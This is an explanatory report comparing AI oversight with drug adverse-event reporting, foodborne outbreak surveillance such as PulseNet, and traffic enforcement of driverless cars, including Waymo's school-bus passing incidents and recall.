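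A doctor who treated one of the 30 patients could not have known any of this. Livers fail for many reasons, such as alcohol, viruses and other medicines, and liver failure in a patient taking drug X looks much like liver failure in a patient who isn't. Food-safety laboratories can match bacteria from different patients by their genetic fingerprints, but a damaged liver seldom carries a mark that identifies the drug. A regional centre would not have known much more. If the 30 cases were spread evenly across France's 31 centres, each would have about one, and none would reach the minimum of five.

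The ratio doesn't measure how often the drug causes harm, because none of the four numbers counts the people who took it. Thirty reports might come from 3,000 patients or from three million. The ratio can also change when the danger hasn't. If a news story about nausea prompts another 2,000 people to report feeling sick on drug X, liver injuries then make up 30 of 3,000 reports, or 1%, and the ratio drops from 6 to 2 although the number of liver injuries is the same.

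Under-reporting has little effect on the ratio as long as it is even across harms. If doctors report 6% of everything, each harm's share of the reports stays the same. The ratio becomes distorted when doctors report some harms more readily than others, as the British figures suggest they do.

For these reasons, analysts treat a high ratio as a reason to look further. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre ranks possible signals partly by how many countries the reports come from and how complete they are, so a regional pharmacologist's phone calls affect what international analysts examine first. In France, the national agency then asks regional centres to review the available evidence on the drug, according to the consultancy ProductLife Group.

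### What one doctor's experience can rule out

Prescribing a drug many times without trouble is weak evidence that it is safe, though a doctor may conclude that it is. The rule of three, the rule of thumb that put a ceiling on errors in Utah's prescribing trial, shows how weak. If the risk to each patient is *p*, the chance that *n* patients all escape harm is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*, so the rule sets the ceiling at three divided by the number of patients.

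Even if a drug harms none of 3,000 patients, the risk could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000. If a million people then took the drug, it could harm 1,000 of them. Drug trials before approval often include only a few thousand people, so agencies need reports afterwards. A family doctor who had given the drug to 300 patients and seen no harm could rule out only risks above about 1 in 100.

The rule also assumes that the observer would recognise a case on seeing one. Two famous drugs show when that is true.

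### Thalidomide and Vioxx

The German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and doctors in many countries prescribed it for morning sickness. In 1961 William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney, delivered several babies with severely malformed limbs and noticed that their mothers had taken it. In a letter to *The Lancet* that December, he reported severe abnormalities in almost 20% of babies whose mothers had taken the drug, compared with about 1.5% of babies generally. Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, had independently reached the same conclusion by questioning mothers, and had warned the company in November. Sales in Germany and Britain stopped within weeks. By then the drug had harmed more than 10,000 babies.

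McBride could make the link from a handful of cases because most obstetricians see no such malformation in an ordinary year and the drug greatly raised the risk. He also knew both what the mother had taken and how the baby was born. Many other doctors saw only the baby, and it was easy not to ask about a mild sedative taken months earlier. Even this harm, about as conspicuous as a drug reaction can be, went unexplained for about four years.

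The painkiller Vioxx, which Merck launched in 1999, raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Many of the people who took it were older patients with arthritis, some of whom would have had heart attacks anyway. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004 after a trial of about 2,600 people comparing Vioxx with a placebo. Each year, 1.5 of every 100 people on Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 0.78 of every 100 on the placebo.

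At those rates, no single doctor, however careful, could have detected the added risk. A doctor with 200 patients on Vioxx for a year would expect three such events, compared with about 1.6 if the same patients had not taken the drug. But numbers this small vary a lot by chance. About one doctor in five would see three or more events among 200 patients who were not taking Vioxx, and about one in five would see one or none among 200 who were.

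Pooling was also not enough without a sound comparison. In a 2000 trial, patients taking Vioxx had more heart attacks than those taking naproxen, an older painkiller, but Merck argued that this was because naproxen protected the heart. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and colleagues later used the records of about 1.4 million patients of the health insurer Kaiser Permanente, which showed who had taken which painkiller and who had developed heart disease. They estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

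### Reports on AI medical devices

American law applies a similar reporting system to medical devices that contain AI. In March 2026 the FDA launched a single public system to replace seven databases, which together took in about six million reports a year on drugs, devices, foods and other products. Device reports back to 1986 are now searchable, while the old public database covered only the last decade, according to Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026). Easier searching helps only if the reports contain the facts needed to judge whether the device caused the harm.

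Babic, Cohen and colleagues (*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, 2025) found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 on AI devices that the FDA had cleared. More than 98% of those reports concerned fewer than five devices.

| Missing fact | AI devices | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
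| When the event happened | 32% | 22% |

The missing locations matter most in deciding who can oversee AI. A model may do well in one hospital and badly in another, as Epic's sepsis model did, but nobody could use these records to compare places. A county health office could not even use the location field to find reports from its own hospitals.

The reports also show how hard it is for the people who file them to tell whether a device caused the harm. The database listed two deaths, both among users of a blood-sugar monitor, and neither report gave any sign that the device was to blame. Another report recorded an injury in a case where heart-scan software appeared to have missed a patient's heart disease, but the manufacturer later traced the error to a human analyst. Babic and colleagues want an independent investigation of serious injuries and deaths before reports are filed, which would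 resemble the French system.

Some faults cannot be detected from any single report. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that estimates an 80% chance of a disease for each of 100 patients. If only 30 have the disease, the device is badly wrong. But none of the 70 healthy patients could show that from their own result, since an 80% chance of disease leaves a 20% chance of being healthy.

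Most AI medical devices have no adverse event reports. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found reports for 5.2% of the devices cleared up to July 2023 and recalls for 5.8%, so at least some recalled devices had no reports. *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?*, an informal count by the consultancy Hardian Health, lists 244 stand-alone AI products, mostly for reading medical scans, with no American reports or recalls.

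The lack of reports does not show that these products are safe. If one of them had read 100,000 scans and contributed to a serious missed diagnosis in one of every 1,000 scans, it would have contributed to 100 harms. Even if doctors reported only 6% of those, as in the median drug study, the FDA would have about six reports. Zero reports across 244 products means that hospitals barely use them, they do much less harm than this, or doctors report software errors even less often than drug reactions. Hardian Health thinks the third explanation is right, since radiologists readily describe the software's mistakes in conversation.

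Records outside the United States don't fill the gap. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* describes a search of several regulators' databases. The researchers had to screen entries by hand because the standard device names have no codes for AI, and the amount of detail varied between countries and between reports. An analyst needs to know which reports concern AI before computing a ratio like drug X's.

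### Which AI harms people can recognise

The comparison with drugs suggests asking how often a harm linked to AI also happens without it, and whether anyone nearby knows both that AI was involved and that the harm followed.

| Harm | How common without the AI | What could establish the link |
|---|---|---|
| A monitor fails to send an emergency alert | Rare if the equipment works | The staff who expected the alert |
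| Police arrest an innocent person after a face-recognition match | Wrongful arrests have other causes, but the person knows the match is false | The person arrested, if police disclose the match |
| A sepsis alarm misses patients | Doctors often catch sepsis late without an alarm | Alerts compared with patient records |
| Software misses slightly more tumours in one group of patients | Radiologists miss tumours too | Later diagnoses, compared between groups |
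| A hiring tool rejects too many women | Most applicants fail anyway | Results for all applicants |

The monitor and the arrest resemble thalidomide, and a local body could reasonably rely on complaints about them. The other three resemble Vioxx, because every individual case has an ordinary explanation and the AI's effect shows up only as a higher rate of such cases.

Suicides linked to chatbots don't fit neatly into either group. Adam Raine's parents could read what ChatGPT had written to him, which is far more evidence than a drug leaves. But suicide has many causes. As with Vioxx, finding out whether chatbots raise or lower the number of young people who die by suicide would require comparing users with similar people who don't use them.

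A pharmacologist can rarely give a patient the suspect drug again, but a developer with the logs can often rerun the same input to see whether the system repeats its mistake. This can settle whether the model produced a bad output, but not whether that output caused the harm. The developer also needs to have kept that version of the model, and even then a chatbot may answer differently each time.

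Proposals for AI reporting mostly copy the drug model. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues propose starting with compulsory reports of a narrow set of severe events and leaving lesser harms to voluntary reports. This would keep the burden low and suit failures that people can recognise, but it would do little for a hiring tool or a sepsis alarm, where the people harmed don't know it. Babic and colleagues' proposal is closer to what those cases need. Manufacturers would report every three months on changes in a device's training data and conditions of use, and would check how well it performs for different groups of patients. An overseer would still need to know how many times the device was used and how similar patients fared without it.

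## Does pooling reports reveal what no single place can see? Evidence from food safety

The cases for national and international oversight both assume that some harms become visible only when reports from many places are combined. Pooled reports on medicines partly support this, but examining a damaged liver seldom reveals which drug harmed it. Food poisoning often leaves better evidence, because the bacterium is still in the patient's stool and a laboratory can match its DNA to that of bacteria from patients in other states. Officials can therefore pool food-poisoning cases with or without DNA matching, and the results are very different.

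### From a stool sample to a recall

In the United States, investigators usually detect outbreaks through PulseNet, a network of public laboratories. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public-health agency, coordinates it. For salmonella, the work runs roughly like this:

1. A patient sees a doctor, who sends a stool sample to a clinical laboratory. The laboratory finds salmonella.
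2. The laboratory reports the case to the local or state health department and sends the bacteria to a public-health laboratory.
3. The public-health laboratory, which usually belongs to the state, reads the bacterium's DNA and uploads the result, its "fingerprint", to PulseNet.
4. The CDC looks across the whole country for clusters, meaning more matching fingerprints than usual in a short time.
5. County and state health workers interview the patients about what they ate, where they shopped and which restaurants they visited.
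6. The FDA, or the Department of Agriculture for meat and poultry, follows the suspect food back through shops and distributors, often with help from state inspectors.
7. Laboratories check the food or the factory for the same fingerprint, and the company recalls the product.

National agencies do little of the fieldwork. They mainly contribute the comparison in step 4, and they depend on local staff for the interviews that link a cluster to a suspect food. CDC notes that some outbreaks end before investigators have enough information to identify the food.

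PulseNet began in 1996 with ten laboratories tracking a single bacterium (Swaminathan, Barrett and colleagues, 2001, *PulseNet*). By its twentieth anniversary it had 83 laboratories and identified about 1,750 clusters a year, of which nearly 250 crossed state lines (Ohio State, *EHE's Robert Scharff examines impact of CDC's PulseNet*). About six in seven clusters therefore lay within one state, whose own laboratory could in principle have found them, so the national database matters most for the clusters that crossed state lines.

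### Twenty counties and one bad product

Suppose 20 counties each expect 10 salmonella cases a month, and a contaminated product adds two cases to each. The product carries a strain that normally turns up once a month in all 20 counties combined.

| What officials look at | Expected | Observed | Chance of at least that many without the bad product |
|---|---|---|---|
| All salmonella, one county | 10 | 12 | About 30% |
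| All salmonella, 20 counties | 200 | 240 | About 0.3% |
| The product's strain, 20 counties | 1 | 41 | Practically zero |

No county would find 12 cases unusual. The pooled total of 240 suggests an outbreak, but the evidence is weaker than 0.3% implies, because reported salmonella cases also vary with the weather and how often doctors test. An official who investigated every such increase would find many false alarms. With the fingerprint, there are 41 cases where one would be expected, which leaves no reasonable doubt that there is an outbreak.

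Interviewers can also use the fingerprint to decide which patients to call. Only 40 of the 240 patients, or one in six, ate the bad product, so if interviewers called everyone, the other 200 would describe unrelated meals. Among the 41 patients with the matching fingerprint, 40 ate it.

A fingerprint is much less useful without pooling. Each county would have two patients with the same strain, which could be a coincidence. If the 200 ordinary cases are spread evenly over 200 equally rare strains, a county with 10 cases will see some matching pair by chance in about one month in five. County officials also could not know that the strain was rare without records from elsewhere. Pooling is needed to gather enough cases, and the shared identifier is needed to separate the relevant ones from the rest.

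### Hamburgers in four states

In the winter of 1992–93, before PulseNet existed, hundreds of people fell ill after eating hamburgers from Jack in the Box restaurants. The cause was *E. coli* O157:H7, which can lead to haemolytic uraemic syndrome (HUS), a form of kidney failure that mostly strikes young children. Washington State had required reports of the infection since 1987, according to CDC. It was the first state to do so, and by 1993 only a fifth of states had followed, according to Food Safety News' *Outbreak Detection Since Jack in the Box* (2013).

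On January 13, 1993, a doctor told Washington's health department about a cluster of children with haemolytic uraemic syndrome (HUS). That weekend, officials compared 16 early patients with neighbours of similar age and traced the illness to a restaurant chain. A recall of the contaminated meat began on January 18. CDC's *Multistate Outbreak of Escherichia coli O157:H7 Infections from Hamburgers* shows how differently the four affected states fared, although restaurants in all of them had received the meat.

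| State | Cases eventually found | What officials there knew |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | 477 | Identified the source five days after the doctor's call |
| Nevada | 58 | Las Vegas laboratories were not using the culture medium that reveals the bacterium |
| California | 34 | San Diego County learned of a child's infection in late December and found eight more cases, but four of the nine patients had eaten at Jack in the Box and four at another chain |
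| Idaho | 14 | Found its cases after Washington's report |

CDC concluded that the other three states might never have recognised the problem without Washington. That supports sharing information, but a national database would not have replaced Washington's work. Pooled laboratory reports from the four states that December would have included nothing from Las Vegas, because no laboratory there was looking for the bacterium. After laboratories there received the right culture medium, they found the outbreak strain in one patient, 38 days after the illness began.

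After Washington's finding, the other states knew what to ask. The recall recovered 272,672 patties, about a fifth of the suspect meat, and prevented some of the harm. Healio's *Lessons in surveillance* (2009) cites experts who believed the recall may have spared as many as 800 people.

### Sprouts in Germany

Germany had a national reporting system when an outbreak of a rarer strain of *E. coli* began in May 2011, but a hospital noticed it first. Doctors and laboratories reported cases to the local health office, which reported to the state, which reported to the Robert Koch Institute, the national public-health agency. The law allowed 16 days for a report to get from the local office to the institute. Altmann, Wadl and colleagues (2011), in *Timeliness of Surveillance during Outbreak of Shiga Toxin–producing Escherichia coli Infection*, found that the typical report took seven days before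 the outbreak and eight in its early weeks.

On May 18 a Hamburg hospital told a local health office about three children with HUS. The city had recorded only 21 cases in the previous six years, or about 3.5 a year. The institute learned of the cluster by email the next day. By then 147 people in Hamburg had fallen ill, including 48 who had HUS or later developed it. Local offices had received reports on nine of the 147 (Tahden, Manitz and colleagues, 2016, *Epidemiological and Ecological Characterization of the EHEC O104:H4 Outbreak in Hamburg*). Altmann and colleagues think the national system would have detected the outbreak considerably later without Hamburg's message.

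A week after the alarm, Hamburg's health minister announced that the city's laboratory had found toxin-producing *E. coli* on cucumbers from Spain, before the laboratory had compared the strain with the one in the patients. Shoppers across Europe stopped buying Spanish vegetables. Within days, further tests showed that the strains were different. Investigators eventually traced the illness to fenugreek sprouts from a farm in Lower Saxony, and on June 10 the authorities advised people not to eat raw sprouts. The outbreak reached 3,816 cases and 54 deaths, and travellers carried the infection to 15 other countries.

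In 2013, Parliament changed the reporting law to give local and state offices one working day to pass on cases instead of a week. Schumacher, Diercke and colleagues (2017), in *Timeliness in the German surveillance system for infectious diseases*, compared about 665,000 cases from before and after the change. Local offices' median time fell from four days to one, and the reports were no less complete. State offices had typically passed cases on the same day even before the change, so nearly all the delay had been local. After the change, local offices still sent only 58% of cases within one working day, compared with 98% for state offices.

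In Washington and Hamburg, doctors could recognise the problem because HUS is rare and frightening, much as McBride recognised thalidomide's effects. Pooling reports is more useful when a product harms a few people in each of many places. In 2024, listeria in Boar's Head deli meat sickened at least 61 people in 19 states, or about three in each. Health departments could connect such scattered cases because the bacteria matched. Even so, a state health department, Maryland's, supplied key evidence linking the illnesses to the meat, according to Consumer Federation of America's *Food & Agriculture*.

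### How much illness PulseNet prevents

In 2016 the economist Robert Scharff and colleagues estimated that PulseNet prevents about 276,000 illnesses a year and saves $507 million in medical costs and lost work. States had joined the network at different times and uploaded different amounts of data, so the researchers could compare the states' rates of reported illness from 1994 to 2009. States that uploaded more had lower rates afterwards. Scharff attributes this to food companies taking more care once investigators could trace outbreaks to them.

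The estimate is plausible but far from certain. States that upload more may also inspect their restaurants better, which would make the estimate too high. But states that upload little still benefit when other states' data make a national food company more careful, which would make it too low. The researchers also scaled up reported cases to allow for unreported illnesses, so any error in the scaling affects the total. The CDC, which runs PulseNet, funded the study and employed some of the researchers. According to Ohio State, the estimate also leaves out the value of lives saved and the costs to companies of improving their practices.

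A second calculation, which depends on fewer assumptions, counts only the cases that faster recalls prevented: 16,994 of salmonella and 2,819 of *E. coli* a year. These are about a fourteenth of the illnesses in the larger estimate, but preventing them was worth $37 million, five times PulseNet's annual cost of $7.3 million. PulseNet therefore looks like good value even to someone who rejects the larger estimate.

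Later research on genome sequencing, which reads almost all of a bacterium's DNA, is similarly uncertain. *A systematic review of economic evaluations of whole-genome sequencing* cites an American estimate of 25,595 illnesses prevented, with a range of 9,619 to 43,589.

### Why some states find more outbreaks

A pooled database contains only the outbreaks that somebody detects and reports. White, Tillman and colleagues (2022), in *Foodborne Illness Outbreaks Reported to National Surveillance, United States, 2009–2018*, examined 8,131 outbreaks that each took place within one state. The ten states that reported the most averaged 62 outbreaks a year per 10 million people, and the ten that reported the fewest averaged 9. The low-reporting states had about the same rates of salmonella infection as the high-reporting states, so their food was probably not much safer. They seem to have missed the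 smaller outbreaks, since their typical reported outbreak had ten patients, compared with six in the high-reporting states.

White and colleagues also compared states where the state health department runs investigations with states where local departments do. The arrangement made no apparent difference to how many outbreaks a state reported. Funding did appear to matter: high-reporting states received a median of $1.30 per person in federal grants for detecting infectious disease, against $0.44 in low-reporting states. Money may not be the whole cause, since a capable health department may also be better at winning grants.

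Investigation methods also seem to affect how often states report outbreaks. *Effect of Salmonella Cluster Detection and Investigation Methods on Outbreak Reporting* (2026) draws on a survey of all 50 state health departments. States whose interviewers used a standard questionnaire reported salmonella outbreaks at a rate 155% higher than other states, and states that routinely interviewed every patient had a rate 85% higher than those that did not. Funding and membership of federal training and support programmes explained more of the variation than any single practice.

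### Cuts to American surveillance

In July 2025 the CDC cut back FoodNet, a programme that works with ten states to measure how common food poisoning is. The CDC now requires those states to track two pathogens, salmonella and toxin-producing *E. coli*, down from eight. FoodNet staff check with laboratories to make sure every diagnosed infection is counted. The programme covers about 15% of Americans and has typically cost under $7 million a year.

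The agency said that funding had not kept pace with the cost of tracking all eight pathogens. Its parent department added that other systems still cover the other six. Minnesota and Maryland kept tracking all eight, while Colorado said it might have to cut back, according to CIDRAP's *CDC cuts back foodborne illness surveillance program*. In June 2026, Bill Marler, a lawyer who represents victims of food poisoning, compared the government's cuts to turning off smoke detectors (Marler 2026, *We’re turning off the smoke detectors on America’s food supply*).

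Cyclospora, a parasite that causes weeks of diarrhoea, was one of the six. In the summer of 2026 it caused a record outbreak, which investigators traced to iceberg lettuce from central Mexico. *Parasitic outbreak linked to iceberg lettuce is over* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the CDC had counted 12,883 cases in 21 states when it declared the outbreak over on September 11. A day earlier, *CDC reporting almost 20,000 confirmed patients in Cyclospora outbreak* (Beach, 2026) had put confirmed cases at almost 20,000. The gap suggests that investigators could not tie thousands of patients to the lettuce. Cyclospora is much harder to fingerprint than salmonella because laboratories can't grow it.

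The evidence doesn't settle whether the FoodNet cut is to blame for a slow response. When the cut became public, Craig Hedberg of the University of Minnesota pointed out that PulseNet and related programmes do most of the outbreak detection. The CDC had also lost about 30% of its workforce, which could itself have slowed a response. The cut more clearly damages measurement, since officials now have a weaker baseline for judging how unusual a bad summer is.

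### Food alerts between countries

European countries also differ in how many outbreaks they detect. *The European Union One Health 2020 Zoonoses Report* gives reporting rates from 0.02 outbreaks per 100,000 people in Romania to 5.9 in Slovakia, a gap too wide for differences in hygiene to explain.

Countries share warnings about known hazards more reliably. An EU country that learns of a serious risk from food must immediately tell the European Commission, which passes the warning to the other members through the Rapid Alert System for Food and Feed. The World Health Organization and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization run a voluntary worldwide counterpart, INFOSAN. A useful alert names the product and its batch number, so shops in other countries know what to take off the shelf. Fast alerts can also spread mistakes. In 2011, Spanish cucumber growers lost sales after an alert wrongly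 linked their crop to an E. coli outbreak in Germany.

### What could serve as a fingerprint for AI

Food investigators use the strain to link patients and the batch number to show shops what to remove. AI oversight would need something similar to each.

A model's version number is the equivalent of the batch number. Suppose 200 hospitals of the same size use a sepsis alarm that misses 40% of cases, and an update at ten of them raises their rate to 60%. The pooled rate rises only to 41%, too small a change to notice, but sorting the reports by version shows that the updated alarm misses 60% of cases and the old one 40%. Epic's customers were split between two versions of its model in 2025, so pooled results without the version would have been hard to interpret. The record should also include local settings, since hospitals set the alarm at very different thresholds.

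Salmonella in a patient's stool is the likely cause of the illness, but a chatbot's version number shows only that someone used that version, not that it caused the harm. If 90% of chatbot users have the same model, about 90% of the users who come to harm will have used it, even if it had nothing to do with the harm. To link cases the way a shared strain does, investigators would need to find the same failure in each one, such as the same dangerous answer to similar questions. Only logs can show that, as they did for OpenAI after the Hugging Face intrusion.

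Some of the pieces already exist:

- In 2023 OpenAI began attaching a "system fingerprint" to some of the responses it sends to software developers, so that they could tell when its underlying set-up had changed.
- The US road-safety regulator's crash form asks for the version of the driving software, though companies can claim that it is confidential, and the public data often omit it.
- The EU's AI Act includes a duty to build automatic logging into high-risk systems.
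- The OECD has its common reporting framework for incidents.

No public body appears to collect version numbers and failures across companies the way PulseNet collects fingerprints across states. A shared incident form would help only if it recorded the version, the settings and the exact time of use, so that someone could find the matching log. The person harmed often can't supply those facts. A salmonella patient doesn't need to know the strain, because the laboratory identifies it from a sample, but a rejected job applicant has no such sample to provide. The employer or hospital that used the system would have to record the details.

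Logs also raise a privacy problem that bacteria don't, because a chatbot log may contain someone's most private thoughts, and few people would want it in a national database. The developer could instead keep the log and give each response a code, which a hospital or school could include in its report. A national agency could then count the codes by version and ask the developer to compare the logs behind them. The agency would still have to trust the developer's comparison unless it could inspect a sample of the logs.

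An AI reporting network could start with one kind of product, as PulseNet started with one bacterium. Sepsis alarms would be a good choice because hospitals already record the alerts and which patients developed sepsis. Many hospitals would need money and staff to compare the two, just as the low-reporting states seem to need more of both to track food poisoning.

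## Do higher levels act on what local bodies report? Evidence from traffic enforcement

Washington State's warning about hamburgers and the Hamburg hospital's call about sick children both reached officials who acted on them. Proposals to divide AI oversight between levels of government depend on this happening routinely. If a city watches how people use AI and a national agency watches how companies build it, someone at the agency has to read the city's reports, act on them and tell the city the result. Supporters of national oversight tend to assume this will happen, and conclude that a city needs only a way to report. Defenders of local and state oversight doubt it, and want local bodies to have their own powers in case the agency doesn't respond.

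American road safety offers evidence on this, because three levels of government have shared the work for decades.

| Level | Job | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Local police and some school districts | Enforce the driving rules | Tickets, crash reports and, in some districts, video from cameras on school buses |
| States | Write traffic laws, license drivers and, in some states, issue permits for driverless cars | Licences, convictions and crash files |
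| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | Sets safety standards for vehicles, investigates defects and can order recalls | Complaints from the public, manufacturers' reports and national crash statistics |

Levels of government can mostly work separately when they oversee human drivers. A city officer tickets someone for running a red light, the state adds the conviction to the driver's record, and most states report convictions to the driver's home state. NHTSA doesn't need to know about the ticket because it regulates the vehicle, including details such as whether an autonomous vehicle needs a foot brake. It dropped the foot brake requirement for autonomous vehicles in June 2026, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*.

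In a driverless car, the driver is part of the vehicle, so an illegal turn may be a sign of a defect in every car that runs the same software. A police officer who sees the turn has evidence that NHTSA needs.

### A car with no driver to ticket

In September 2025 police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn and had to let it go, because there was no driver to ticket. Parking tickets can still be issued to driverless cars because the penalty falls on the vehicle's owner. San Francisco gave Waymo 589 parking tickets in 2024, 4,178 in 2025 and another 4,131 by July 19, 2026, according to Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026). That is about 80 a week in 2025 and 145 a week in 2026. Part of the rise probably reflects Waymo's growing service. Waymo says it is learning from its cars' mistakes.

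For moving violations, California created the "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", which police have been able to issue since July 1, 2026. The notices go to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars. California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. An officer who observes an alleged violation can tell the car's remote operator that a notice is coming, and then leaves it in the car with the registration papers. The officer can also hand it to company staff at the scene or send it to the company.
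2. The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours. The limit is 24 hours if the officer has marked it for priority review because the driving looked dangerous.
3. A company that misses the deadline may lose its permit or face restrictions on it.

The DMV then investigates and decides what the company has to fix. If the company can't fix the problem, the DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit (The Washington Times, 2026). The notices appear to carry no fine. In TechCrunch's *How do you issue a ticket to a robotaxi?*, industry insiders said the data would matter more than money.

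The procedure's weak point is that it relies on the accused company to send the notice to the DMV. It doesn't have the officer send a copy, so a company might withhold a notice without being caught. It also doesn't provide for a reply to the police, who may never learn what the DMV decided. As of early December 2026, public reports of an actual notice are hard to find, though police may have issued some without publicity.

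California also now lets local officials restrict driverless cars' access to an area during an emergency, without depending on a reply from the DMV (Rodriguez, 2026, *Driverless cars can now get citations*).

### Waymo and the school buses

Austin's school district could already fine Waymo. The district's buses carry cameras that film cars passing while the stop arm is out, and it sends the vehicle's owner a $300 ticket.

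On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around the front of a stopped school bus while children were getting off, and a video of it reached the news. Waymo's monitoring detected a car passing a school bus that same day, although Waymo did not say where. The first of 12 tickets the company later linked to the fault dates from September 25.

NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17. Its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists one report from the media and none from the manufacturer. But NHTSA knew that Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles in July and were adding about two million a week, so officials judged that similar incidents had probably happened already. They were right, since at least one ticket came before the investigation. However, the 100 million miles were a poor basis for that judgment because the fault was only about a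 month old.

Waymo found why its cars were passing school buses and explained the cause in the recall report it filed with NHTSA in December, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its engineers had designed the cars to avoid holding up certain vehicles, including buses. A software release dated August 20, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes wrongly calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to get out of the way. Engineers identified this fault, which no bus camera could have shown, in October while investigating why their cars were passing more school buses.

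Waymo installed a fix between November 5 and November 17. By then Austin's school district was compiling its own record, which eventually listed 19 times that Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* describes one case in which a car drove on just after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. At least five of the 19 came after Waymo said it had issued an update. Some of those cars may not have received it yet, since the installation took 12 days.

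Particle.news' *Waymo Recalls 3,067 Robotaxis Over Software That Passed Stopped School Buses* reports that on November 20 the district asked Waymo to stop operating while children travelled to and from school. Waymo refused. Techyes' *Waymo school buses probe* reports that four days later NHTSA emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped or planned to. The local complaint reached the national agency quickly, but the agency responded only with a question, and Waymo kept operating. The city could not step in either, because Texas has barred cities from regulating driverless cars since 2017.

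Waymo's safety board decided on December 2 to issue a recall, after considering how often human drivers pass school buses. The company announced it on December 5 and filed it on December 10. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. It put Waymo's explanation on the public record and gave NHTSA a remedy to hold the company to.

The violations continued. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the preliminary findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and makes recommendations but can't order changes, on a violation in Austin on the morning of January 12, 2026. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on East Oltorf Street. Its software sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"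 The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five ordinary passenger cars also passed the bus.

The November fix stopped the software from putting a clear road for the bus ahead of waiting for the children, whereas in January the problem was a person giving the wrong answer. The two failures would have looked the same on bus video alone, but investigators could tell them apart because they also had an account of the exchange with Michigan. The board made Waymo and the school district parties to its investigation, so the organisations that hold the two kinds of evidence are both taking part.

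By January 23, when the board opened that investigation, the district had counted 23 incidents, according to Education Week (2026).

### Crashes count, near misses don't

Waymo had no duty to send NHTSA a crash report on any of these incidents. Since June 2021, a standing order from NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving, so the agency does not have to rely on police to notice and record that a computer was driving. But the order defines a crash as a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death, so passing a school bus without hitting anything does not count.

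Eleven days after the incident on East Oltorf Street, a Waymo car struck a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The child suffered minor injuries. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later, and NHTSA opened an investigation (NHTSA, 2026).

In June 2025, NHTSA extended the deadline for companies to report serious crashes from one day to five. It also stopped requiring reports of minor collisions likely to have caused less than $1,000 of damage. Both changes reduce paperwork, but the second makes crash reports harder to compare across years. It may explain some of the fall in robotaxi crash reports per million miles between 2024 and 2025.

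Waiting for a crash is also a slow way to find a fault like Waymo's. If one illegal passing in 10,000 ended in a collision, cars would have to pass about 7,000 school buses illegally before there was an even chance of a crash report. The cameras in Austin gave a warning after a handful of illegal passings.

California collects some earlier warnings. Its DMV uses NHTSA's 2025 rules for crash reports, but it also requires companies to report mileage, stuck cars and police notices. A car that passed a bus without a collision would still go unreported under these rules unless an officer issued a notice.

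### Did the fix work?

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query", an inquiry into whether a recall solved the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles, and that NHTSA says most of the incidents came after Waymo finished installing the fix. The query will also look for the causes of the later incidents. It replaces an investigation that NHTSA had kept open since October 2025, but it began ten months after the January incidents in Austin.

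Waymo replied that it had greatly improved how its cars behave around school buses and had "received no citations since March". The lack of citations is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a citation requires a camera or an officer to catch the violation.

NHTSA's statement is also harder to interpret than it sounds, because it fits either a fall or a rise in the weekly rate of incidents after the fix. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete. Nearly a year followed, with perhaps 35 weeks of school. If cars had passed buses 10 times before the fix and 11 times after it, most incidents would have come after the fix, although the weekly rate would have fallen by more than two thirds. If they had passed buses 10 times before and 100 times after, the rate would have more than doubled.

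The totals would show which is closer to the truth, but Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that NHTSA has marked them as confidential. The public part of the filing lists eight tickets from Austin. The district's own count rose only from 19 to 23 between late November and late January, so most of its incidents don't appear to have come after the fix. Either Austin recorded many more passings after that, or NHTSA's total includes incidents from elsewhere, probably from Waymo's own records. The district supplied much of the early evidence but can't check NHTSA's total.

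| Question | Who could answer it in the school-bus case |
|---|---|
| Did something go wrong? | The school districts, from bus cameras, and whoever filmed the car in Atlanta |
| Did the AI cause it? | Waymo for the autumn incidents; federal investigators are still working on the January ones |
| How often, out of how many uses? | Waymo and NHTSA have counts of incidents, but no public figure exists for how often the cars met a stopped school bus |
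| Why? | Waymo's engineers for the autumn incidents; nobody yet for all the later ones |
| Did the fix work? | Austin's cameras gave the first sign of trouble, and NHTSA is still investigating |

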